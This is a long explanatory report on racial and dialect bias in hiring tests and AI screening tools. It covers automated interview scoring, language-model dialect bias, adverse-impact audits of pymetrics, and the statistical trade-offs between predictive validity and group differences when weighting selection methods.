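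Liu, McNeney and colleagues, in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, studied a complete system at Amazon. Recent hires recorded answers to five workplace scenarios, and a language model learned to predict the average rating psychologists gave for communication, decision-making and similar skills. The model received only the transcript, because voices strongly indicate characteristics such as gender. Accent could still affect the transcript, with error rates of 11% for American accents, 18% for Indian accents and 21% for Chinese accents.

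*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports much larger samples from video interviews. The table gives each group's d relative to White participants, and the video interview figures are for communication skill.

| Assessment | Group | d, human ratings | d, machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon simulation | Black | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Amazon simulation | Hispanic | +0.24 | +0.16 |
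| Amazon simulation | Asian | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Video interview | Black | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Video interview | Hispanic | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Video interview | Asian | −0.18 | −0.04 |

The Black–White gaps are far smaller than those on verbal tests, but these systems measure different skills. The Amazon participants had already passed a demanding selection process. Only 29 of them were Black, so the margin of error on that d is about ±0.4. About 70% of the people in the Amazon comparison were also in the model's training data, so its agreement with the raters looks better than it would for new applicants.

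The video interview study has large samples, with 5,241 Black applicants in the human ratings for communication and 17,075 in the machine scores. Across the study's 15 skills, Black applicants averaged 0.01 standard deviations above White applicants in human ratings and 0.05 below them in machine scores. This small shift may not come from the machine, because the two sets of figures cover different numbers of applicants. To isolate the machine's effect, humans and the machine would have to score the same answers.

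A larger group difference (d) in machine scores than in human ratings may not mean bias. At Amazon, Asian participants who had spent most of their lives outside English-speaking countries scored 0.56 below White participants in human ratings and 0.68 below in machine scores. Transcription errors could have widened the gap, but so could removing noise from the human ratings, because noise shrinks d. Two psychologists rating the same person agreed poorly, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 to 0.29. Liu and colleagues put the reliability of the averaged ratings above 0.9, but that figure fits an average of all 40 raters. Only five or six people rated each participant, which gives a reliability of 0.57 to 0.71 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the reliability was 0.67, removing the noise would raise the gap in human ratings from 0.56 to 0.68, the same as in the machine scores.

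Human ratings are also a poor standard of fairness. If the raters mark down a dialect, a machine that agrees with them perfectly will do the same. Raters' judgements may depend on their own culture too. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) explored this possibility by asking evaluators in two countries to assess hiring materials.

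Software can also estimate verbal ability from an interview. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models to predict measures of verbal and general ability from mock interviews. People's words were the best predictor, and adding tone of voice or non-verbal behaviour did not improve the predictions. A vendor therefore has little reason to analyse applicants' voices or faces for this purpose. The evidence for the scores' validity was mixed. A model trained to predict scores on a biased test would also tend to reproduce the test's bias.

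### Language models and African American English

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the person who produced it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when the researchers named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect implied race. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback. Removing names and racial labels from an application therefore does not remove every sign of race.

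Newer models show similar behaviour. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models in a housing setting and found that they associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions than standard American English with the same meaning. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) found more bias when a model compared tweets in two dialects than when it judged each tweet alone. Further training reduced the average bias for some traits in single tweets, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants against one another may therefore get more biased results than one who has it score each answer separately.

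Dialect can also affect the training of language models. Developers often use a reward model, a program that rates possible answers, to teach a language model which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate, on average, with African American English.

In these experiments, models mostly described people or chose between texts rather than marking answers against a scoring guide. A detailed guide might reduce the effect, but an employer would have to test that. Whether dialect should affect the score depends on the job. Standard written English is a reasonable requirement for an editor, but a score for reasoning or customer service should not fall because somebody said "She happy".

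### What a convincing audit needs

*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) describes a widely used set of checks that David Williamson and colleagues proposed in 2012. An auditor compares human and machine scores on reliability and the size of group differences, and checks how closely the two correlate in each group. The auditor also checks how well the machine scores predict a second human rating or an outside criterion.

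A machine that copied biased raters could pass every check that uses only human ratings, so auditors need an outside criterion, such as customer complaints or blind-graded work samples. They also need to compare people of equal ability, because a difference in scores may otherwise reflect a difference in the quality of the answers. *Invisible Filters* (2025), for example, found that GPT-4o and Gemini scored anonymised interview transcripts from India and the UK differently, but different people had given the answers. Auditors can hold the content constant by having speakers with different accents record the same script, or by rewriting one answer in two dialects.

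An audit also needs a sample large enough to detect bias. Suppose human and machine scores for the same answers correlate 0.75, and the machine widens the gap between two groups by 0.10 standard deviations. An auditor would need about 780 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Liu and colleagues reported no predictive bias at Amazon, but they estimated that their comparison of Black and White employees had only a 14% chance of detecting a small effect.

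The chief science officer of HireVue, a video interview company, told Axios for *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills. An employer could check this claim only with results broken down by group, including transcription error rates.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) applies its general principles for validating selection procedures to tools that use AI, and it later published recommendations specifically for AI-based assessments. Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing services, lists five principles from the January 2023 recommendations. Scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, be consistent and measure job-related characteristics, and be fair and unbiased. Employers should also use the assessments appropriately, and developers should document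 their decisions so that others can check them. The principles set no minimum sample size and no maximum acceptable difference between groups, so a vendor could report that it had looked for bias after testing only 29 Black applicants.

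## Observed outcomes when employers screen with tests

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many employers use ability tests. Fortune (2025) named Olive Garden and FedEx among the large companies that use pre-employment tests, and reported that 71% of employers think tests predict job success better than CVs. That figure measures employers' opinions of tests rather than their use, and it covers personality tests as well as skills tests.

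Other surveys cover broader practices than testing. *Majority of Employers Use Skills-Based Hiring* (National Association of Colleges and Employers, 2025) reports that almost 70% of employers who recruit new graduates say they use "skills-based hiring". But these employers advised candidates to prepare examples of problems they had solved, which sounds more like an interview than a test. *Using Skills Assessments Over Education, Experience Requirements* (Maurer, 2022) describes a survey of 1,688 members of a professional body for human resources staff. Many valued skills assessments, but these could be typing exercises or reading tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that over 90% of US employers use software to screen or rank applicants, but much of that software only filters CVs.

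Some employers ask for SAT scores. Around 2014, Time's *Your SAT Scores Will Come Back to Haunt You* named Goldman Sachs and the consulting firm Bain among companies that required them from new graduates. The software company Palantir now offers a four-month paid internship to school-leavers who are not at college, and applicants need at least 1460 on the SAT or 33 on the ACT (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO says working at his $316 billion software company is better*). The scheme is small, with more than 500 applicants and 22 interns in its first round (Burleigh, 2025).

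### What a cut-off does to a score gap

The SAT pass rates given earlier came from published scores, but for other tests an employer can estimate pass rates from d and the cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and d is 0.75, close to the Black–White gap in SAT Reading and Writing. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above the White average, it is c + 0.75 above the Black average. Each group's pass rate is the share of a bell curve that lies more than that many standard deviations above the average.

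The table also shows what would happen if the employer could select on job performance itself, where the gap is smaller (the table uses 0.4 standard deviations).

| Cut-off | White pass rate | Black pass rate, verbal test | Ratio | Black pass rate, job performance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the White average | 84% | 60% | 0.71 | 73% | 0.86 |
| At the White average | 50% | 23% | 0.45 | 34% | 0.69 |
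| One standard deviation above it | 16% | 4% | 0.25 | 8% | 0.51 |

The verbal test fails the four-fifths rule at all three cut-offs. To satisfy the rule, the employer would have to set a pass mark that about 91% of White applicants reach, which would screen out very few people. Selecting on performance itself would also break the rule at the two higher cut-offs, so a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 does not show that the test is at fault.

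Raising the cut-off can also make the screen look more or less equal, depending on whether one compares failure rates or pass rates. At the lowest cut-off, Black applicants fail 2.5 times as often as White applicants (40% against 16%). At the highest, they fail 1.14 times as often (96% against 84%). The gap therefore appears to narrow when measured by failure rates, even though the ratio of Black to White pass rates falls from 0.71 to 0.25.

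Palantir's cutoff, a total score of 1460, is higher still. If 5% of White test-takers reached it, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations would mean that about 0.8% of Black test-takers did. The total includes mathematics, but its gap is about the same size as the verbal gap. Pass rates among Palantir's actual applicants may be quite different, because people who know the requirement before they apply are a select group.

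### Selection system bias

An employer may find it odd that a test can exclude more Black applicants than their performance would justify and still predict performance equally well for both groups. Christopher Jencks called this selection system bias. Jencks and Phillips, in *The Black-White Test Score Gap*, put the gap in test scores at about one standard deviation and the gap in performance, when employers do not screen, at about two-fifths of one. (The later meta-analysis by McKay and McDaniel found 0.27, which would make the contrast sharper.)

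The gap between groups is smaller in job performance than in test scores because performance depends on much besides what the test measures. Suppose scores correlate 0.4 with performance, and the groups differ by one standard deviation on the test but not in diligence, tact or anything else that affects the work. The performance gap is then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 standard deviations. One regression line fits both groups, so the test passes Cleary's rule. But an employer who hires on the score alone selects only on the quality in which the groups differ and ignores everything else that affects performance.

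Jencks and Phillips imagine a firm with 300 Black and 300 White applicants for 100 jobs. If the firm could try everyone out and keep the 100 best workers, about 36 would be Black. If it hired the 100 top scorers on a test, about 13 would be Black. The figure of 13 fits a score gap of one standard deviation when the standard deviation is calculated across all 600 applicants. If it is calculated within each group, the figure is 17. The table shows who gets the jobs, assuming the within-group gap and the correlation of 0.4.

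| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Would be among the 100 best performers | 65 | 35 |
| Hired on test score | 83 | 17 |
| Would be among the best, and hired | 31 | 6 |

The test selects 48% of the best White performers but only 16% of the best Black performers. The employer would be unlikely to notice this gap. Among the people it hires, 37% of White employees and 34% of Black employees are among the best performers, so the two groups look about equally good.

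Jencks thought the 36 should be the standard of fairness, which is close to Thorndike's 1971 rule tying selection to the number who would succeed. No firm can try out 600 people for 100 jobs, however, and the test is more useful than hiring at random. Of the 100 people hired on their scores, 37 are among the best performers, compared with about 17 if they were chosen by lottery. The test also passes over 34 of the 65 best White performers, and Jencks and Phillips accept that such a system is unfair to anyone with a low score. But a much larger share of the capable Black applicants lose out, because psychologists happen to have good measures of the trait on which Black applicants are most disadvantaged. This disparity strengthens the case for measuring other qualities as well, though there would be reason to do so without it.

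### What the test replaces

Employers who adopt a test usually replace another imperfect method, often a degree requirement, that may have excluded more or fewer Black applicants. Jencks and Phillips report that among Americans who were in twelfth grade in 1982, 30% of White people and 13% of Black people had a bachelor's degree ten years later. If a verbal test had a Black-White gap of 0.75 standard deviations (d = 0.75) and a pass mark that 30% of White applicants reached, 10% of Black applicants would pass. Replacing the degree requirement with this test would therefore have excluded slightly more Black applicants, unless the employer also lowered the pass mark. The degree figures are over thirty years old, so an employer would need current ones for its own applicants.

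In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied what happened when a national retail chain added a computerised test to its informal hiring process. The test measured personality, not verbal ability. Scarborough was affiliated with the test's supplier, which provided the data under an agreement that left the conclusions to the researchers.

Until June 1999, people applied to the chain on paper, and store managers phoned those they wanted to interview. Over the following year, all 1,363 stores installed kiosks where applicants answered 100 personality questions in about 20 minutes. The manager received a colour for each applicant: red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but the firm strongly discouraged them from hiring red applicants,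 who made up less than 1% of hires.

The stores got their kiosks at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare tested and untested hires from the same months while allowing for lasting differences between stores. Their data covered 8,363 tested and 25,561 untested hires. Tested hires stayed in the job 10% to 12% longer, a gain of about 23 days for both Black and White workers. The Black share of hires fell by an estimated 0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Black workers had made up 18% of untested hires, so the results rule out a large fall in that share but not a small one.

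Yet Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the test on average. Autor and Scarborough explain the result with a model in which managers have a view of each applicant before any test. If the test puts Black applicants at no greater disadvantage than the managers' own judgements did, it mostly helps managers choose better within each group. Black hiring falls appreciably only if managers had judged Black applicants more favourably than their test scores would suggest, and it rises if managers had judged them more harshly.

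Autor and Scarborough also simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and managers. Only the combination of an unbiased test, unbiased managers and White applicants who were more productive on average fitted both the hiring and the job-tenure figures. This conclusion is less certain than the hiring result because it uses job tenure to measure productivity. Before testing, White hires stayed 45 days longer than Black hires. If Black workers left sooner because managers gave them worse shifts, the simulation would wrongly count that as lower productivity. They concede that, if tenure is a racially biased measure, they have shown only that the test was no more biased than the managers.

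The chain's test also had a fairly small racial gap. About 28% of Black and 21% of White applicants fell in the red band, so a rule that rejected everyone in it would have passed 72% of Black and 79% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.91. A verbal test with a gap of 0.75 standard deviations and the same White pass rate would have passed 52% of Black applicants. Autor and Scarborough accept that a test with a larger gap might have changed who got hired, although they expect employers to allow for known group differences. Their result is good evidence that a score gap need not reduce minority hiring, but much weaker evidence that a verbal test would leave hiring unchanged.

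In the study, after every store had a kiosk, the chain hired 10.2% of its White applicants and 7.2% of its Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71. This ratio is easy to misread because it combines all the stores. If Black applicants tended to apply where there were fewer vacancies, it could be this low even if each store hired both groups at the same rate. No one can compare it with the ratio before testing, because the chain had not kept its paper applications.

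### Adverse impact one position at a time

Combining results across positions can also hide adverse impact. pymetrics, which screens applicants for large employers, analysed its own recommendations across all its clients and found no racial differences big enough to break the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022 and examined each position separately. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

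pymetrics does not give a verbal test. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, the company trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. About 42% of applications fall short. With some 2,400 applications for the average position, a recruiter is unlikely to look at those.

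Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90% of the White rate, which is what a score gap of about 0.15 standard deviations would produce. At the same White pass rate, a verbal test with a gap of 0.75 standard deviations would pass 29% of Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues counted the positions where a group's selection rate broke the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual because testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences by chance.

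| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | Extra recommendations if rates had been equal there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.6% | 25.9% | 30.7% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 5.3% | 14.7% | 18.5% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 647 |
| White | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1,519 |

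With the ordinary threshold, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. (The researchers' own summary for the public, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of applications.)

The 82 flagged positions made up a tenth of the total but received a quarter of the Black applications. They averaged nearly 490 Black applications each, about three times as many as the others. This is partly because the same difference in recommendation rates is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply. If a model recommends 58% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.72, but about 75 people from each group must apply before the difference is significant even at the ordinary threshold. A small position that was not flagged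 may therefore be no fairer than a large one that was.

Stanford HAI's example of one vendor that screens for both warehouse and finance jobs, with invented numbers, shows how a combined figure can look fine.

| Position | White applicants | White passes | Black applicants | Black passes | Black rate as a share of White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 | 80 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 1.00 |
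| Finance | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 400 | 230 (57.5%) | 400 | 270 (67.5%) | 1.17 |

The finance model passes Black applicants at well under four-fifths of the White rate, and no position favours them. The vendor appears to favour Black applicants when the positions are combined, but only because more of them applied for the job with the high pass rate. Since the warehouse results don't help a Black applicant for the finance job, the position-by-position count is the better guide to what applicants face. It also matters for New York's law on auditing hiring software, discussed later.

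Only about 40% of the applicants in this count gave their race. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so they expect that they missed some adverse impact. They probably did undercount the affected positions, but if applicants who gave their race differed from those who did not, the pass rates could also be too high or too low. The count also applies a US rule to many people outside the United States, since the applicants came from many countries and the most common city was London.

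Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone did the job, so they could not tell whether the games in the flagged positions picked up traits that matter for the work or unrelated differences. Nor could they tell whether the games measure those traits equally well in each group. The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before use, perhaps because the applicants for a particular job differ from the people on whom the company checks its models. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

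### Repeated rejection by a shared vendor

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant's results can affect more than one job application. The vendor pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Different clients usually have different models, but 42 models served more than one employer, and someone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score twice.

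Among people who made four applications through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3% (0.42⁴). Of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected every time. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

In an earlier experiment, Patrick Kline and others sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening.

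The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, so employers tend to reject the same weak candidates even when they don't share a vendor. If four employers, deciding independently, each rejected 20% of the stronger half of applicants and 64% of the weaker half, each would reject 42% overall. All four would reject 8.5% of applicants, which is close to the 10% at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicant quality, so nobody can say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

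The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied everywhere. Each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. Since people don't apply everywhere in practice, the researchers then drew positions only from those that shared applicants with the positions a person had actually chosen. Under this restriction, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

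A vendor that reused verbal test scores would create the same problem. An applicant whose ability is exactly at the pass mark has an even chance of passing on any given day. That applicant has a one in 16 chance of failing with all four employers if each gives its own test, but a one in two chance if the four share one score and one pass mark. Letting applicants retake the test within weeks would reduce the damage from a single bad day, but it would not help people whom the test consistently underestimates.

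## Screening models that take test scores as inputs

A screening model that combines a verbal test score with other inputs usually weights them to best predict an outcome among current or past employees, often supervisors' ratings. It then applies the same weights to new applicants. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of 18 vendors, who typically kept race out of the inputs, but warns that this alone cannot guarantee unbiased decisions.

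The effect of leaving race out of a screening model depends on what is wrong with the test score. The examples below use two groups of equal size, A and B. In each group, ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unless stated otherwise, the test has an error variance of 0.25 in both groups, and job ratings equal ability plus random noise.

### A score that understates one group

Suppose the test understates the ability of everyone in group B by half a point. With a pass mark of 1.5, an applicant whose true ability is 2 passes 84% of the time in group A but 50% in group B. Deleting race from the data does not help, because every group B applicant's score is still half a point too low.

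A model with no other inputs cannot correct the error either, because any formula that gives a higher rating for a higher score ranks applicants in the same order as the test.

Other inputs can offset part of the bias if the job ratings are fair. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A went to certain schools, and people from these schools are no more or less able than anyone else. In the training data, people from these schools do better at work than their test scores predict, because most of them belong to group B, whose ability the test understates. A standard regression therefore adds 0.23 to their predicted ratings. The gap between the groups' average predicted ratings, which should be zero, falls from 0.38 to 0.25.

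This correction is crude because it doesn't help the fifth of group B who went to other schools, and it gives the fifth of group A who went to these schools a bonus they don't need. If the schools identified group B perfectly, the gap would disappear, but the model would in effect be using race. Fixing the test is better because it helps everyone whose score is too low.

### A score that is noisier for one group

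A test can also be right on average for both groups but less reliable for one, perhaps because speech recognition software makes more random errors with that group's accents. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B, and the pass mark is again 1.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with a true ability of 2 | 84% | 69% |
| Chance of passing with a true ability of 1 | 16% | 31% |
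| Chance of passing with a true ability of 0 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Share of the whole group that passes | 9% | 14% |
| Average ability of those who pass | 1.61 | 1.11 |

The noise harms the most able members of group B but helps the rest. Few people have an ability as high as 2, so more of group B passes overall. An auditor who compared only the pass rates would find adverse impact against group A, whose rate is 62% of group B's. If the pass mark were −1.5, which most people reach, the noise would instead lower group B's pass rate to 86%, compared with 91% for group A.

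A race-blind regression uses one slope for everyone. In this example the slope is 0.62, although the correct slopes are 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The regression predicts a performance of 1.23 for anyone who scores 2, but people with that score average 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B.

A model that used each applicant's group as an input would forecast more accurately, but it would put able people in group B at an even greater disadvantage. It would discount their scores more heavily, so a B applicant would need a score of 2.4 to get the same forecast as an A applicant with 1.5. A member of group B with a true ability of 2 would then pass only 34% of the time.

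### When dropping a noisy test helps

An employer might respond by dropping the test. In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) studied this choice with a mathematical model of a selective college. In the model, two groups have the same spread of ability, but the college's information about one of them is less precise. The college knows each applicant's group, corrects for any constant bias, and admits the applicants with the highest estimated ability.

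When everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from each group, because the college has less information. The effect on the badly measured group's share of places depends on the rest of the application. The table applies their formula to the noisy test above, for an employer who accepts the top 10% of applicants.

| Error variance of everything except the test | Accepted with the test | Accepted without the test | Average ability of those accepted, with and without the test |
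|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both groups | A 11.2%, B 8.8% | A 10%, B 10% | 1.52, 1.24 |
| 0.25 in A, 2 in B | A 12.2%, B 7.8% | A 14.8%, B 5.2% | 1.52, 1.34 |

In the first row, the test is the only input that is less precise for group B, and dropping it gives the groups equal shares. In the second row, the rest of the application is even less informative about group B than the test is. Dropping the test then cuts group B's acceptance rate by a third, even though the test measures group B badly. Something like this could happen if recruiters knew group A's schools and previous employers but had never heard of group B's.

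The calculation changes if some people cannot take the test. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the test raises the disadvantaged group's share when the proportion of that group able to take it falls below a certain level. In the second row, that level is about 52% of group B if everyone in group A can take the test. The closest parallel in hiring is an applicant who gives up on a long online test because of a poor connection or a shared computer. Applicants may also avoid a test they expect to fail. Garg and colleagues report that after the University of California, Berkeley dropped its GRE requirement, graduate applications rose by 19% overall, while doctoral applications from under-represented minorities rose by 42%. Other changes during the pandemic may have contributed.

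They also simulated two colleges competing for the same students. When the test was costly to take, the more popular college did best by requiring it only if its rival did. An employer whose competitors do not test may therefore lose good applicants by requiring a test.

Most hiring models, unlike this college, do not use race. Garg and colleagues compared the two approaches in one simulated setting, where the inputs were more informative about group A and group B had less access to the test. Dropping the test widened the gap in admission chances between equally able applicants from the two groups at every level of ability when the college used group membership, but narrowed the gap among the most able applicants when it did not.

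Narrowing the gap this way can leave both groups worse off. If a race-blind regression replaces the college in the first row of the table, applicants with a true ability of 2 pass 84% of the time in group A and 75% in group B. Without the test, both rates fall to 57%, so an able applicant in group B would still rather take the test, even though the results are less equal. A more reliable test would reduce the difference without this loss.

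### A fair score and unfair job ratings

Even if the test is sound, the ratings used to train the model may be biased. Suppose the two groups are equally able and have the same average test score, but supervisors rate everyone in group B 0.3 lower than their work deserves. If the test score is the model's only input, its predicted ratings will still show no average gap between the groups.

Adding the information about schools brings the bias back. People from those schools now receive lower ratings than their scores predict, so the model deducts 0.18 from anyone who went to one. This puts group B's average rating 0.11 below group A's. When the test was biased and the ratings were fair, the same input reduced the gap. A developer cannot tell whether an input linked to race is harmful without knowing which is biased, the test or the ratings.

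Such inputs are easy to miss in text. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about sex. If managers gave one sex lower ratings, a phrase such as "my husband" could help predict the ratings simply because it suggests the speaker is a woman. A model that uses interview transcripts can draw on thousands of words and phrases, so removing the obvious ones leaves many others.

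The test score can also carry some of the raters' bias if the groups differ in ability. Suppose group B's average ability is 1 lower and supervisors still rate its members 0.3 too low. The regression weight on the test rises from 0.83 to 0.88, because a low score now partly indicates that a person belongs to the group supervisors underrate. If the model has other inputs, the test counts for slightly more than it should.

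As with the interview scorers described earlier, checking the model's accuracy against the same ratings will not expose the problem.

### An accurate score that barely matters for the job

A verbal test may measure both groups equally well and still be a weak predictor of job performance. When the test is a screening model's only input, this weakness doesn't affect who passes. The model ranks applicants in the same order whether the test's correlation with performance is 0.05 or 0.50, so the full score gap between the groups carries over to the pass rates.

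A regression with other inputs gives a weak test less weight, but even a small weight can create a gap between groups in the ratings. Suppose a verbal test correlates 0.1 with performance, and White applicants score 0.75 standard deviations higher on it than Black applicants. A structured interview correlates 0.3 with performance, shows no gap and is unrelated to the test score. The most accurate combination of the two correlates 0.32 with performance, compared with 0.30 for the interview alone, but it creates a gap of 0.24 standard deviations in the ratings. If 25% of White applicants pass, only 18% of Black applicants do, a ratio of 0.72. An employer who looked only for the most accurate model would keep the test despite the very small gain in accuracy.

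A model can give test scores much more weight if the developer trains it on past hiring decisions instead of job performance. If recruiters relied heavily on the test, a model that copies their decisions will too, even if the test is unrelated to the job.

### Changing the weights

An employer that uses several inputs can reduce the gap in pass rates between groups by giving less weight to the inputs with large score gaps. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, developed a method that finds the weights giving the highest average performance among those hired for every attainable ratio of Black to White pass rates. Economists call these weights Pareto-optimal because no other weights would improve either the ratio or performance without worsening the other. The same weights and pass mark apply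 to every applicant.

Their main example has four inputs: a general ability test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness questionnaire and biodata, which are scored questions about a person's background. A quarter of the applicants are Black, and the employer hires 15% of all applicants.

| Aim | Weight on ability test | Black pass rate as a share of White rate | Average performance of those hired (standard deviations) |
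|---|---|---|---|
| Highest performance | 28% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Performance 5% below the highest | 9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| No weight on the ability test | 0% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule satisfied | 0% | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Giving up only 5% of the performance gain raises the share of Black applicants hired from 5.5% to 8.3%. Meeting the four-fifths rule requires giving up 40%, because the interview and biodata also show gaps, and the method then puts 79% of the weight on the conscientiousness questionnaire.

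The results depend on estimates of each input's validity (its correlation with performance), its gap between groups and its correlation with the other inputs. De Corte and colleagues varied every estimate by up to half its value in either direction, then compared their weights with alternatives that had done worse on both performance and pass rates under the original estimates. Their weights still did better on both in 61% to 70% of comparisons, and did worse on both in at most 3%. An employer can therefore use the method with rough estimates, but should not treat the exact figures as a forecast.

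According to newer estimates, reducing the weight on ability tests lowers predictive accuracy less than earlier estimates implied. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report the revised validities alongside the racial gaps. The table's third column gives the value that validity exceeds in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | Average validity | Validity exceeded in 90% of settings | Black–White gap (d) |
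|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata weighted to predict performance | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The gap on job knowledge tests was measured among people already in the job, so it is probably larger among applicants. Work samples, which many people regard as a fairer alternative to ability tests, show a gap nearly as large.

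Sackett and colleagues also calculated what happens if an employer using six selection methods gives the ability test no weight. The combined validity drops from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, and from 0.61 to 0.56 on the newer ones. For an employer hiring the top 15% of applicants, the smaller drop lowers the average performance of recruits from roughly 0.95 to 0.87 standard deviations above the average applicant's.

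In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) reach a stronger conclusion: leaving out general ability tests usually has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. They also find that, because scores on the other selection methods also differ between groups, reaching a pass-rate ratio of 0.80 still lowers validity somewhat, though less than researchers used to think.

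The loss of 0.05 is compatible with the claim of little or no loss, because that claim applies when another method replaces the ability test. Sackett and colleagues compared sets with the same number of methods and found that those with and without an ability test had almost the same average validity. An employer who removes the test without replacing it should expect some loss.

The alternatives also have practical limits. A firm with 5,000 applicants cannot give each one a structured interview, and a school-leaver has little job knowledge to test. Sackett and colleagues therefore still see a place for ability tests in quick, high-volume screening and in jobs with long, expensive training, where ability predicts learning well. Their estimates are for general ability, and verbal skill may matter more than those estimates suggest in jobs that require writing clear letters.

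Olenick and Somaraju make the opposite objection in *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration*, arguing that such comparisons still underestimate the benefits of diversity. De Corte's method, for instance, measures quality as the average performance of the people hired, so it leaves out any effect that a mixed workforce has on the firm as a whole.

### Penalising group differences

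Machine learning offers a more automatic method. Developers ordinarily train a model to minimise its prediction error, but they can instead train a penalised model, which minimises that error plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' ratings. They use race to calculate the penalty during training, but the finished model does not use race to rate applicants.

Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for HireVue, tested this method on video interviews from real applicants. They compared it with a procedure that repeatedly removes inputs that both widen the gap and lower validity. Both methods reduced group differences while maintaining validity, and the penalty worked better. The finding is plausible because a model with thousands of inputs can usually predict about equally well in many ways, some of which produce smaller gaps.

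Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, prove that if an ordinary model does not already meet the target for group differences, constraining it to do so will almost always create predictive bias. This means that the same rating will go with different average performance in each group. Overall validity does not show this bias, which arises even when none of the inputs is biased in this way.

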